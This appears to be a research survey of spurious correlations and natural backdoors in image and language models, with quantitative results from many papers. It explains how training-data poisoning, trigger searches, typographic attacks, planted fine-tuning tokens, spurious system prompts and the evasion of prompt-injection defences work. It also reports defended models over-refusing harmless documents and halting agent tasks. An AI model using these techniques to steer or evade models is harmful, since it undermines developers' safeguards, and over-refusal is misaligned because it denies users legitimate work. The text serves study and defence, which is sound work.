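Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri describe this case in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* and measure how few examples a network needs. They used MNIST and Fashion (images of clothing), with 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000. They chose a target class, such as the digit zero, and added a fixed pattern to between 1 and 5,000 of its training images (at most 1,000 for CIFAR-10). They tried seven patterns, including small marks near a corner and random noise across the whole image. Every marked image kept its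 correct label, so a person checking the labels would have found nothing wrong.

To measure what the networks learned, the researchers defined a spurious score. If f_c(x) is the probability that the model gives to target class c for image x, and s is the pattern, then

spurious score = share of test images for which f_c(x + s) − f_c(x) > ε

The threshold ε is 1 divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for these datasets, so an image whose probability of being a zero rises from 0.05 to 0.20 counts even if the model still labels it a seven. The score is therefore more sensitive than an attack success rate, and a high score does not prove that an attacker could change the label. The score also has no control pattern, so the useful comparison is with a network trained on unmarked images.

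With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly after one to three marked images on all three datasets and for both target classes tested. Three images are 0.005% of a training set of 60,000. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. On MNIST, for example, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% across all the networks. Accuracy on test images carrying the pattern began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked images, roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the data.

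Patterns that changed the image more produced higher scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 between the size of the change and the score. Small marks were much harder to learn, and the deeper image networks did not learn them at all. More parameters did not always make a network more vulnerable. VGG16, with 134 million parameters, was slightly less affected than ResNets with fewer than 2 million.

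A simpler model helps to explain why so few examples can be enough. The researchers analysed linear regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of the inputs, on data where a share γ of the target class carries the pattern. Let r be the squared strength of the pattern divided by the variance of the background noise in the same inputs. When γ is small, solving their equations without regularisation shows that the pattern's effect on the prediction is approximately this fraction of its limit:

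(γr/2) / (1 + γr/2)

For a clear pattern with r = 1,000, the effect reaches half its limit when 0.2% of the target class carries the pattern, and 91% of its limit when 2% does. The researchers call this steep rise near zero a phase transition. The result applies to linear regression, and they do not claim it carries over to neural networks.

The log-odds formula also gives a cue more weight the more consistently it goes with one label, while the number of times it appears affects only how certain that estimate is. If a pattern appears in ten training images, all from one of two equally common classes, its weight is ln(10.5/0.5) = 3.04 after adding half an image to each count, a usual correction for small samples. That is slightly more than the 2.94 for a background that appears in every picture and matches the label 95% of the time. The rare pattern has no counterexamples, so nothing in training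 pushes its weight back down.

A rare feature has almost no effect on average accuracy, but an attacker can put it in every input. The same applies to planted correlations, since a small number of poisoned documents can create a backdoor in a language model.

Noise patterns are unlikely to occur by accident, so the researchers also tested natural contexts using NICO++. They removed every training picture with a particular context, such as autumn, and then put back a few pictures of one object, such as aeroplanes, in that context. In five of nine trials, ten such pictures were enough to make the network mislabel other objects in that context as that object significantly more often. With dim light or grass as the context, 100 pictures always had a significant effect. The trials tested whether an effect exists, and a significant effect may still be too small to be much use to an attacker.

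Two standard techniques reduced the reliance. Adding random noise to the training images makes the pattern stand out less, which lowers r. Weight decay penalises large weights, which discourages a network from relying heavily on a feature that helps on only a few images. At the right strength, both techniques lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on images with the pattern, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Neither removed the correlation completely. Gradient clipping, which limits how far any one update can move the weights, could not reduce the reliance without also reducing ordinary accuracy.

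Deleting the marked images after training did not work either. The researchers trained for another 70 passes through the data without those images, and separately tried a method that estimates what the weights would have been without them. The spurious scores stayed about the same in both cases. A developer who discovers such images late may therefore have to retrain the model from scratch.

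## Exploitable features in ordinary image data

An attacker can sometimes get the effect of a backdoor from a model that nobody has tampered with. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples, as illustrations rather than measurements. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a classifier trained on ImageNet label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to pictures makes models trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to label them "deer".

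Antlers and tennis balls are part of what their labels describe, unlike the grass in pictures of cows, so they are not spurious features in the same sense. *EX-RAY* (2021) shows a similar case in a clean ImageNet model, where a natural trigger for the junco, a small bird, contains a bird's eyes and beak. The weakness lies in how the model uses such features. None of the other nine classes in CIFAR-10 has antlers, so the rule that antlers mean deer works on the training pictures. A horse with pasted antlers is still a horse, so an attacker who gets the answer "deer" has exploited a shortcut. The tennis ball is a less clear case, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label and a photograph of a dog behind a ball arguably has two correct ones.

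### Searching clean models for triggers

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models from the internet for natural counterparts to 20 kinds of backdoor that other researchers had planted by poisoning. Forty of the models were image classifiers, half trained on ImageNet and half on CIFAR-10. The rest were 14 language models and two models that analyse software.

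The simplest trigger is a patch. If x is the original picture, δ the pattern and m a mask with values from 0 to 1, the altered picture is, pixel by pixel,

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

Where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. To find a patch, the researchers adjusted m and δ to minimise

(loss for the target label) + λk · (size of change / β)ᵇ

The first term falls as the model becomes more confident in the target label. The second penalizes the patch's size, where β is the size limit, λ and k set the strength of the penalty, and b is greater than 1, so the penalty rises steeply as the patch grows. For most trigger types, this took 100 ordinary pictures for a CIFAR-10 model and 300 for an ImageNet model. A trigger counted only if it was no larger than the planted one it imitated.

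They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, adding a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, made the classifier assign the target label to 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. The planted patch it imitated covered 4.6% of the image. The next table gives success rates for some of the trigger types on the 20 CIFAR-10 models.

| Trigger | Change to the picture | Average success | Lowest model |
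|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | Half the picture comes from another class | 99.95% | 99.9% |
| Invisible | Faint change everywhere | 95.5% | 73.5% |
| Style (DFST) | Colours of a sunrise | 89.8% | 74.1% |
| Patch | Small patch | 88.3% | 75.9% |
| Reflection | Faint second image, as if in glass | 79.7% | 60.5% |
| Filter | Photo-app filter | 68.0% | 29.5% |
| Warp (WaNet) | Slight bending of lines | 31.5% | 18.9% |

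These figures are a little high because the researchers reported the best of five or six target labels for each model and measured success over the whole test set, a tenth of which already belongs to the target class. If the model gives all of those pictures the target label, excluding them lowers the average for warping from 31.5% to about 24%. The composite result is the least surprising, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. A picture that is half aeroplane and half car may not have one correct label, and the researchers used a limit on the size of the change as a substitute for human judgement.

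The list of triggers is also incomplete. The researchers searched for a kind that nobody had planted before, a fixed change to an image's frequencies, and found one that succeeded 89.4% of the time on average across 20 models. It looked like raindrops or ripples on water.

A search of this kind needs the model's weights, and it can find weaknesses that have little to do with the training data. To test where the triggers came from, Tao and colleagues built four that worked on three CIFAR-10 classifiers at once and tried them on five others with different designs. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time. One trigger that changed the whole image's style succeeded only about half the time on three of the models, well above the 10% expected from guessing. Tao and colleagues concluded that the dataset was the main cause and that the models had probably learned the same low-level spurious features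 from it.

Optimised triggers don't always transfer to other models like this. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes images built to match a chosen target in an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers for search and comparison. Images made for one version of CLIP succeeded 93.9% of the time on that version, 1.1% on another version of CLIP, and 0.6% on a different encoder, DINOv3. An attacker who knows which encoder a search system uses can still use such images against it. But a high success rate on one model is poor evidence that a trigger reflects a correlation in the data. Tao and colleagues have better evidence because they tested other models, although they optimised on three models at once, which favoured triggers that transfer.

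Existing scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of the 315 natural ones. STRIP, another defence against planted backdoors, overlays each incoming picture with clean ones and raises an alarm if the model's answer stays unusually stable, as it tends to with a planted trigger. Against natural patches that worked on pictures of any class, STRIP let through at least 20% of the attacks on 17 of 20 ImageNet models. The researchers explain that natural triggers consist of features the model normally uses, so they blend in with the features of the overlaid pictures.

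Retraining on the triggers worked better. For one CIFAR-10 model, it cut the success rate of patches from 95% to 27% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points. Composite triggers still succeeded every time.

### Patterns taken from the dataset

Mandal and colleagues started with ImageNet's pictures and labels and used models only to test what they found. This kind of search compares how often a feature appears under different labels. In an invented example, a collection has 1,000 labels with 1,000 photographs each, and 20,000 of the million photographs carry a watermark. If the watermark were unrelated to the labels, about 20 photographs under each label would carry it. If 300 photographs under one label carry it, the watermark is about 15 times as common there as elsewhere.

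A large search will also find links that arise by chance. Testing 10,000 patterns against 1,000 labels takes ten million tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 500,000 would pass even if no pattern had a real link to any label. One remedy is a much stricter threshold, here 5 in a billion. Another is to check each link on photographs not used in the search. These checks establish that a link is real, but they cannot show that it is spurious or that a model uses the pattern. Stripes, for example, would pass every test as a sign of a zebra because they are a real feature of the animal.

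Mandal and colleagues therefore tested the surviving patterns on models. The patterns changed predictions in a more targeted way than generic corruptions such as blur or noise, which can make a model wrong without giving an attacker any control over its answer. The patterns work on several architectures, so the cause is more likely to be the dataset than the peculiarities of one network.

An attacker who can shift a model's prediction in a known direction can't necessarily control its top answer. In the invented example, only 300 of the 20,000 watermarked photographs, or 1.5%, have the linked label. If a model gave the watermark no more weight than these counts justify, adding it to a photograph would raise that label's probability from 0.1% to 1.5%. The label would move up the ranking, but the top answer would usually stay the same. A planted trigger can give the attacker more control because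 they can make sure it appears with only one label.

Three independent patterns of this strength would together raise the probability from 0.1% to about 77%. A network may also give a pattern more weight than the counts justify, as did the networks that ignored the vehicles and used only the digits. A single watermark would be enough to cause a false alarm in a filter that flags every image with more than a 1% chance of showing a weapon.

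Mandal and colleagues recommend that people who audit datasets treat spurious structure as a possible attack surface as well as a source of bias.

### Backgrounds that mislead many classifiers

Backgrounds can be used to test more concretely whether classifiers share a weakness. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and had 40 ImageNet classifiers choose among the eight object labels. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest pairing, the one-to-one match of objects and backgrounds on which they did worst, then tested the other half on that pairing and 200 random ones.

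To control for the effect of pasting, Li also pasted each object back onto its own surroundings. In the second half, Li left out any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800.

On the photographs used to choose the hardest pairing, accuracy was 7.4 percentage points lower with that pairing than with random ones. This could partly be luck, because the pairing that scores hardest out of 40,320 will look harder than it is. On 1,600 new photographs, the 14 classifiers that passed the pasting test still averaged 43.7% accuracy with the hardest pairing, compared with 50.3% with random pairings.

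An average gain of 6.6 points is small for an attacker, but the effect depends heavily on the object, and an attacker would choose objects for which it is large. The next table shows the changes in accuracy by object, in percentage points, compared with the same object on plain grey. It covers the first set of photographs and the classifiers used to choose the pairing.

| Object | Clouds | Grass | Sea | Building |
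|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −4.2 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Cat | −8.0 | −23.9 | −23.7 | −13.5 |
| Truck | −1.3 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Dog | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

Someone trying to hide an aeroplane from these classifiers could put it in front of a building, but changing the background would barely help hide a dog. Aeroplanes against buildings and trucks against the sea also produced most of the drop on the new photographs. Without those two objects and two backgrounds, the remaining drop was too uncertain for Li to count as transfer.

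Some of the effect may come from clutter, since a building has more edges and detail than a cloud. But the sea is often fairly plain, and sea backgrounds reduced accuracy on aeroplanes far more than clouds did, which suggests that the classifiers have learned to associate aeroplanes with the sky. Li measured only lost accuracy, and an attacker who needs a particular wrong answer would have a harder task.

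### Text placed in the picture

Models that connect images with language can use written words as a shortcut for identifying objects, which an attacker can exploit with a handwritten note. In this kind of typographic attack, a model shown an apple with a note reading "pizza" stuck to it may answer "pizza". Words that appear in a picture, for example on packaging or a shop sign, often appear in its caption too, so reading them would have lowered the training loss of CLIP, one of these models. The written word is a spurious feature when the task is to name the object but the core feature when the task is to read a label, so a developer can't simply train the model to ignore all text.

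An attacker who uses text in images doesn't have to search for a trigger, because the target label is itself the trigger. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,162 photographs of hundreds of kinds of real objects with misleading words. The words significantly lowered the performance of the vision-language models tested, including state-of-the-art ones. Models with a vulnerable image encoder were affected most. Those with a larger language model attached to the encoder were less vulnerable and also better at understanding text in images, so a model can apparently learn to read text without taking it as the name of the object.

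Westerhoff and colleagues also found that text added by computer had much the same effect as handwriting. This makes testing easier, and an attacker can prepare pictures on a computer with some confidence that a physical note will work too.

People can easily see a note, particularly if the same word appears on many images. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) therefore studies an attacker who must use a different word on every image in a set. Matching words to images by their CLIP similarity raised the success rate by 21% over choosing words at random. The similarities also helped against InstructBLIP, a different vision-language model, so the attacker can plan the attack using a substitute for the target model.

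Defences exist, but some of the tests for them are small. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) tries to suppress, while the model is in use, the parts of CLIP that respond to written words. Two of its test sets, of 171 and 110 images, contain real objects with sticky notes. With 110 images, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, compared with about three for a set the size of SCAM. The evaluation also includes a larger set of ImageNet photographs to which an image-editing model added text, and ordinary photographs to check whether the defence harms normal use.

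### Finding out what was in the training data

An attacker may want to learn about the training data rather than make the model give a wrong answer. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether the developer trained the model on a particular example. If the training set consists of data from patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's data is in it reveals that person's diagnosis.

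Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, used a strong version of this attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many imitation models, half with the example in their training data and half without it. For each one, the attacker records the log-odds that the model gives to the correct label, and fits a bell curve to each half. The attacker then queries the real model and calculates

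Λ = (height of the "with" curve at the real model's score) / (height of the "without" curve at the same score)

A large Λ suggests that the example was in the training set.

Training examples that contradict a shortcut are easier to detect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both curves have a standard deviation of 1. For a waterbird on land, imitation models trained on the picture have an average score of 3. Models trained without it average −1, because they rely on the background and misclassify the bird. If the real model's score is 2.5, Λ is about 400. For a waterbird on water, the averages might be 4 and 3.5, since the shortcut gives the right answer whether or not the model trained on the picture. A score of 4 then gives a Λ of only 1.1, which is almost no evidence that the picture was in the training data.

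Zhang and colleagues found gaps of this kind in four of five datasets. On Waterbirds, when the attack wrongly labeled 3% of non-training examples as training data, it correctly identified ten times as large a share of the training examples in the most exposed minority group as in a majority group. The gap was also tenfold on CelebA, and about fourfold on MultiNLI and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. The exact ratio for Waterbirds is uncertain because its minority groups are small.

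The exception was FMoW, a set of satellite images with 62 classes, where all groups were about equally exposed to attack. When the researchers merged the classes into four, most groups became harder to attack, but one minority group did not. They suggest that simpler tasks lead models to learn simpler features, which make minority examples stand out.

Training methods that raise worst-group accuracy did not consistently improve privacy. Zhang and colleagues explain that these methods can reduce a model's reliance on a spurious feature when it makes predictions, but do not stop it from memorising examples during training. A developer could therefore fix a model's reliance on a shortcut and still leave it vulnerable to this attack. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the model, protected the worst group when the researchers made it strict enough, but it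 also made the model less accurate.

The face-recognition model that linked pink backgrounds with Tony Blair may be open to an attack that, unlike membership inference, does not need a candidate example. An outsider could submit pictures of other people against backgrounds of different colours and compare the probabilities for "Tony Blair". If pink raised the probability and other colours did not, the outsider could guess that a training photograph showed Blair in front of something pink. This should work best for unusual details, because a link with something common, such as blue sky, could come from many photographs.

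### Using a model for a second task

A classifier may also pick up information about attributes it was never trained to predict. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) tried to extract such information from a finished model without changing it. A program applies the same alteration to every picture, sends the result to the classifier, and translates the output into an answer to a different question. A genetic search finds the alteration by repeatedly varying the most successful candidates. Cerreta and Costa describe the method as a backdoor, though it has no trigger that produces a chosen wrong answer.

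In a demonstration, researchers used a handwritten-digit classifier to distinguish the letters A and B, and it was right on 96.5% of new examples. Their main target was FalconsAI, a commercial-grade filter that sorts images into "normal" and "not safe for work". By altering photographs of faces, they made the filter's two answers stand for two groups of people, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

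| Second task | Accuracy in three runs | Accuracy when the three vote |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white | 73%, 84%, 86% | 87% |
| Aged 25 or under, or older | 65%, 64%, 64% | 68% |
| Male or female | 66%, 66%, 64% | 69% |

The method worked well only on the first task, where the search linked white faces with "not safe for work" in all 12 runs. This could mean that the filter's training data was unbalanced, but Cerreta and Costa say the result is not enough to prove such a bias. The digit classifier had no demographic bias to exploit, so the method may partly use a network's general ability to tell shapes and colours apart.

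The attack faces considerable practical obstacles. One search can take about 26 million queries. This took roughly five hours on the researchers' own computer, but at ten queries a second over the internet it would take a month, and the provider could notice or limit the traffic. The search also uses a map of which parts of a picture matter most to the classifier. The standard way to compute this map requires gradients, so an attacker who could see only the model's outputs would need a substitute model for that step. The attacker also needs labelled examples of the second task, and the researchers used 7,000 for each search. Someone with that many labelled faces could train an ordinary classifier and would probably get better results. The attack's advantage is that the provider does the computing and may take the blame.

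Blurring, compressing, shifting or brightening the altered pictures lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, so light processing of incoming images is unlikely to stop the attack. Cerreta and Costa did not test the more promising defences, such as monitoring queries and checking, before a model is released, whether simple alterations shift its answers in different directions for different groups.

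## Shortcuts in language models

Text classifiers can learn shortcuts from single words, such as the negative words that often mark contradictions in the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues tested how well such cues predict the label by giving a simple classifier only the second sentence of each pair (the hypothesis), without the first (the premise). It labelled 53% of examples correctly in MultiNLI and about 67% in SNLI, another large dataset for the same task. Guessing would score about a third on either dataset.

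An attacker can use the same cues. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace and colleagues searched for short phrases that change a model's output when added to almost any input. Putting "nobody" in front of the hypothesis cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1% on SNLI pairs where the hypothesis followed from the premise. Effective triggers tended to be words already associated with one label in the dataset. A limitation of the attack is that adding "nobody" makes the sentence ungrammatical and arguably changes its meaning.

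### Sentence structure as a cue

Newer language models can also learn shortcuts from grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) study syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur in training data. If most questions structured like "Where is Paris located?" are about geography, a model may treat that structure as a sign of geography. In the paper's main example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure but no meaning.

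To separate structure from meaning, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open language model, by training it further on a smaller dataset of 21,606 examples. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a city is in, and gave each kind of fact its own template. They then tested the model on these facts with several versions of the usual template and the same versions of a template from another subject area. The next table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model.

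| Version of the prompt | Usual template | Template from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Wording from training | 92% | 51% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 43% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 49% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 22% | 27% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 75% | 63% |

Replacing words with their opposites barely affected accuracy, but using another subject's template lowered it by more than 40 points. A model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France would have done well in both cases. Unfamiliar wording does not fully explain the drop either, because accuracy was still 75% on a paraphrase with a new structure. The model with 13 billion parameters was no more resistant, and its accuracy with the training wording fell from 94% to 40%.

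Accuracy fell to 22% when random words filled the usual structure, so structure alone was not enough, despite the Paris example. The training data also made the model unusually likely to learn this shortcut. Every template stated only that two things were connected, so its structure was one of the few clues to which fact the prompt asked for.

The researchers then tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions built from fixed templates. On a tweet sentiment task using synonyms, OLMo 2 scored 85% with familiar templates and 48% with others. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%, but only OLMo 2 is confirmed to have trained on this data. The test also counts a template as familiar if the model answers correctly with its exact wording. A model that responds erratically to wording would do better on those templates too, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the training data.

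Shaib and colleagues also found that reliance on sentence structure can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### Tokens planted in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning can create new shortcuts, either by accident, as when leftover HTML tags appear mostly under one label, or because somebody has tampered with the dataset. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction to it:

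W′ = W + BA

If W is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, then B is 1,000 × r and A is r × 1,000, where r is called the rank. The correction contains 2,000 adjustable numbers at rank 1 and 128,000 at rank 64, compared with a million in W.

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) to training examples with one particular label. In one experiment with IMDB film reviews, they inserted a single date at a random position in every training review with the chosen label, leaving the labels correct. They then added a date to each of the 25,000 test reviews. When the dates had marked negative reviews in training, the model classified 24,686 test reviews as negative, compared with 14,003 for a model trained without dates. Half of the test reviews are positive, so the attack succeeded on at least 97% of the positive reviews.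 When the dates had marked positive reviews, the model classified 24,488 test reviews as positive.

An attacker would not need to know which dates were in the training data. In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, a Brown University thesis that extends the paper, Mateos Salles (2026) explains that different reviews received different dates. The model therefore linked the label with dates in general.

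The effect of rank depends on how many tokens the researchers added. They measured this effect by subtracting accuracy on ordinary test reviews from accuracy on reviews with added tokens that matched the correct label. The next table gives this gap in percentage points for a model with 335 million parameters. Light injection added one token to each affected review, and heavy injection added tokens equal to 10% of the review's length. Both affected half of the reviews with the chosen label.

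| Injection | Token | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Country | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| Light | HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Light | Date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Heavy | Country | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| Heavy | HTML tag | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Heavy | Date | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

With light injection, a higher rank increased reliance on country names and HTML tags but not on dates. With heavy injection, it reduced reliance on all three. Mateos Salles suggests, without claiming a proof, that a planted token shifts the model's internal representation in a single direction, so rank 1 is enough to learn it, while learning to judge reviews takes several directions. Extra rank mainly strengthens the shortcut when planted tokens are sparse, but when they are plentiful, the model quickly learns all it can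 from them and uses the extra rank to learn the task.

A higher rank may shrink the gap partly by improving the model's accuracy without tokens. Because the tokens matched the correct label in these tests, they could help only with reviews that the model would otherwise get wrong. A model that is right 96% of the time without tokens can gain at most 4 points, even if a token controls its output completely. Longer training also shrank the gap. For the smallest model, at rank 1 with heavy injection, it fell from 20.1 points after 500 training steps to 5.3 after 30,000.

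Larger models can be vulnerable too. With heavy injection, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters had a gap of 12.3 points. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a gap below 1 point, but this does not prove that it would resist a token pointing to the wrong label. LoRA is not the root cause, since Mateos Salles found gaps of 1.5 to 14.8 points in five models after ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

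Developers could try to clean the data first by having a language model paraphrase every example. In one comparison, this reduced the share of test examples that an attacker could manipulate from 50.1% to 18.8%. Paraphrasing usually removed dates and HTML tags but often kept names, because names can be worked into a sentence. When the researchers added "Aquamarine" to a short review, the paraphrase used it as the film's title. In eight tests where more than three quarters of the tokens survived, inserting the token for the opposite label changed between 62% and 85% of predictions. Grammar checkers were worse, leaving about 70% to 95% of the names and figures in place.

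The researchers also propose a warning sign based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others. If attention is much more concentrated for one label than for another, the data may contain a shortcut. But in their illustration, the review without a planted token is much longer, and attention tends to spread out more in longer texts. A fair test would compare the same review with and without the token.

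### Steering with irrelevant text

An attacker may not need a correlation in the training data if irrelevant text can steer a model. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for system prompts that change a model's answers without mentioning the task. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer places before a user's question. One language model wrote 24 candidates about unrelated matters such as tone, ritual or persona. A filter rejected any that contained forbidden words, such as "equation" for mathematics questions. The researchers tried the rest on the target model, kept the best five and had the first model write 24 variations on them. They did this three times, using only the target's outputs.

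Some of the spurious prompts were much more effective than a direct instruction. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the instruction "Always pick the first answer" made a small Llama model choose option A 35% of the time, while a spurious prompt raised this to 82%. For OLMo 3, the figures were 24% and 74%.

Other results are less impressive. Prompts meant to make models answer arithmetic problems with prime numbers succeeded 14% to 15% of the time on all four models, which may be little more than the share of problems whose correct answer is prime. A direct instruction worked 66% of the time on the largest model. Prompts meant to produce wrong answers succeeded 72% to 81% of the time on GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions, where random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time.

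These effects could come from a learned correlation, where similar text accompanied certain answers in training. They could also come from sensitivity to the input, since almost any change shifts the output a little, and a search through 96 candidates finds those that happen to shift it in the desired direction. Models trained on similar data should share learned correlations, as the image classifiers tested by Tao and colleagues shared natural triggers, but Batorski and colleagues found that their prompts generally transferred poorly. A prompt optimised for OLMo 3 on medical questions gave only 14% accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 90% for one optimised on arithmetic. The arithmetic prompt gave a small Qwen model 38%, compared with 53% for that model's own best prompt. However, these tests covered only prompts meant to raise accuracy, and a separate search found single prompts that worked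 across several tasks for one model.

The researchers also tried prompts made mostly of gibberish, with just enough English to specify the form of the answer. On GPQA, these raised accuracy about as much as readable prompts did, which suggests that the readable text's meaning did not cause the improvement. They were much less effective at making models choose option A. The largest model chose it 57% of the time, compared with nearly 100% with a readable prompt. But the readable prompts for this goal used themes of being first, so the model may simply have followed an indirect instruction.

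Sensitivity therefore explains the accuracy results better than a learned correlation does, although the researchers leave the mechanism open and their main experiments do not test any link to training data. Developers can't defend against mere sensitivity by removing a correlation from the dataset. An attacker would also need a way to get the text to the model, and most users cannot edit a system prompt.

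*The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) gives evidence that language models can learn a spurious correlation with position. It studies models trained to follow a developer's instructions and treat the user's text as data. When the main instruction came at the start of the input, the model ignored an attack in the user's text. When the researchers inserted uninformative text before that instruction, the model became more likely to output the attacker's word. The model had learned to recognise instructions partly by how close they were to the start. Adding examples with similar insertions to the training data reduced the problem, as one would expect if the training data had caused it.

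### Defences that learn trigger words

Training meant to make the model safer taught it to use position as a shortcut. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that defences against prompt injection have the same weakness. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or web page. Developers can defend a model by fine-tuning it on pairs of attacks and harmless texts. If words such as "bypass" and "override" appear mainly in the attacks, the model can learn to refuse whenever they appear.

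Li and Zhao tested three defences. StruQ marks the boundary between instructions and data, SecAlign trains the model to prefer safe responses, and Meta SecAlign is a version of SecAlign released by Meta. Their harmless texts were technical documents with phrases such as "override timeout settings".

| Model | Defence | Harmless texts refused | Attacks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.0% | 82.7% |
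| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 70.5% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 24.6% | 26.7% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 54.5% | 18.0% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 36.1% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.6% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 0.2% | 68.0% |

In Li and Zhao's test, StruQ and SecAlign caused many false alarms, while Meta SecAlign caused almost none. They report using 61 harmless texts, but no whole number of refusals out of 61 gives 54.5%, 0.6% or 0.2%, so those figures are doubtful. They also designed the test to expose false alarms, so the rates do not estimate how often a defended model would refuse ordinary documents.

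The attacks that got through fit the trigger-word explanation. Instructions encoded in formats such as Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, evaded StruQ 86% of the time and SecAlign 81% of the time on Llama 3. Meta SecAlign missed 53% of direct harmful requests but only 3% of attempts to remove the model's restrictions, and those attempts tend to contain suspicious words. However, some test attacks were harmful requests disguised as fiction. Defences against hidden instructions were not built to stop those, so missing them isn't good evidence of a shortcut.

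If a defended model relies on trigger words, an attacker could avoid those words to get an attack through, or put them in a harmless document to make the model refuse to process it. In an agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, one such refusal can stop the whole task.

Li and Zhao ran agents on 97 harmless tasks and found that StruQ and SecAlign made them fail at the first step 46% to 77% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% without a defence. SecAlign's failures were refusals to use the available tools, while StruQ's were mostly malformed commands. With SecAlign, Mistral's task completion rate fell from 50.5% to 1.0%. The first-step failures happened before the agents had read any outside material, so trigger words in it can't have caused them. These failures are evidence that the defences damaged the agents, but weaker evidence for this shortcut.

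The paper also cites earlier work that found that defended models rely on position and subject matter as well as trigger words. A more direct way to test for reliance on trigger words would be to replace "override" with "change" in the same document and check whether the model stops refusing.

### Testing shortcuts with counterfactual edits

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of test for text classifiers. Its starting example is the word "never" in MultiNLI, where the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word is present. With three equally common labels, this raises the probability of a contradiction from about 33% to about 59%.

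UNMASK first gives a language model batches of training examples without their labels and asks for surface patterns that might serve as shortcuts. Each suggestion must include an executable rule, a line of Python that returns true or false for any input. For example, a rule might return true if the hypothesis contains "never". A computer can apply the same rule to every example, which would be impossible with a vague description such as "negative tone". Another language model checks whether each rule matches its description, and the program merges rules with similar descriptions that pick out largely the same examples.

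A statistical filter then compares how often each rule is true under each label. It corrects for the number of comparisons and repeats the test on held-out examples, which removes most chance correlations. The surviving rules describe the data, so the program next tests the trained model on examples where the cue is present but its usual label is wrong, such as sentence pairs with "never" that are not contradictions. If the model predicts "contradiction" more often for these than for examples without the cue, the rule advances to the final test.

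In the final test, a language model makes a small edit that removes the cue but keeps the correct label. Suppose the premise is "The shop opens every day" and the hypothesis is "The shop never opens". The edited hypothesis might be "The shop stays closed all year", which still contradicts the premise. The rule itself confirms that the cue has gone, and a second language model checks that the relationship between the sentences has not changed. The effect of the cue on one example is

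Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

If the probability of "contradiction" falls from 0.95 to 0.70, Δp is −0.25. UNMASK counts a cue as exploited by the model if the average Δp is negative, large enough in magnitude and statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to two language models trained on MultiNLI. Of ten candidate cues, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by contradiction cues that BERT used, so an attacker who only counted words in the dataset would have wrongly expected those cues to work on both. In a test on sentiment classification, UNMASK found correlations in the data but none that the model used.

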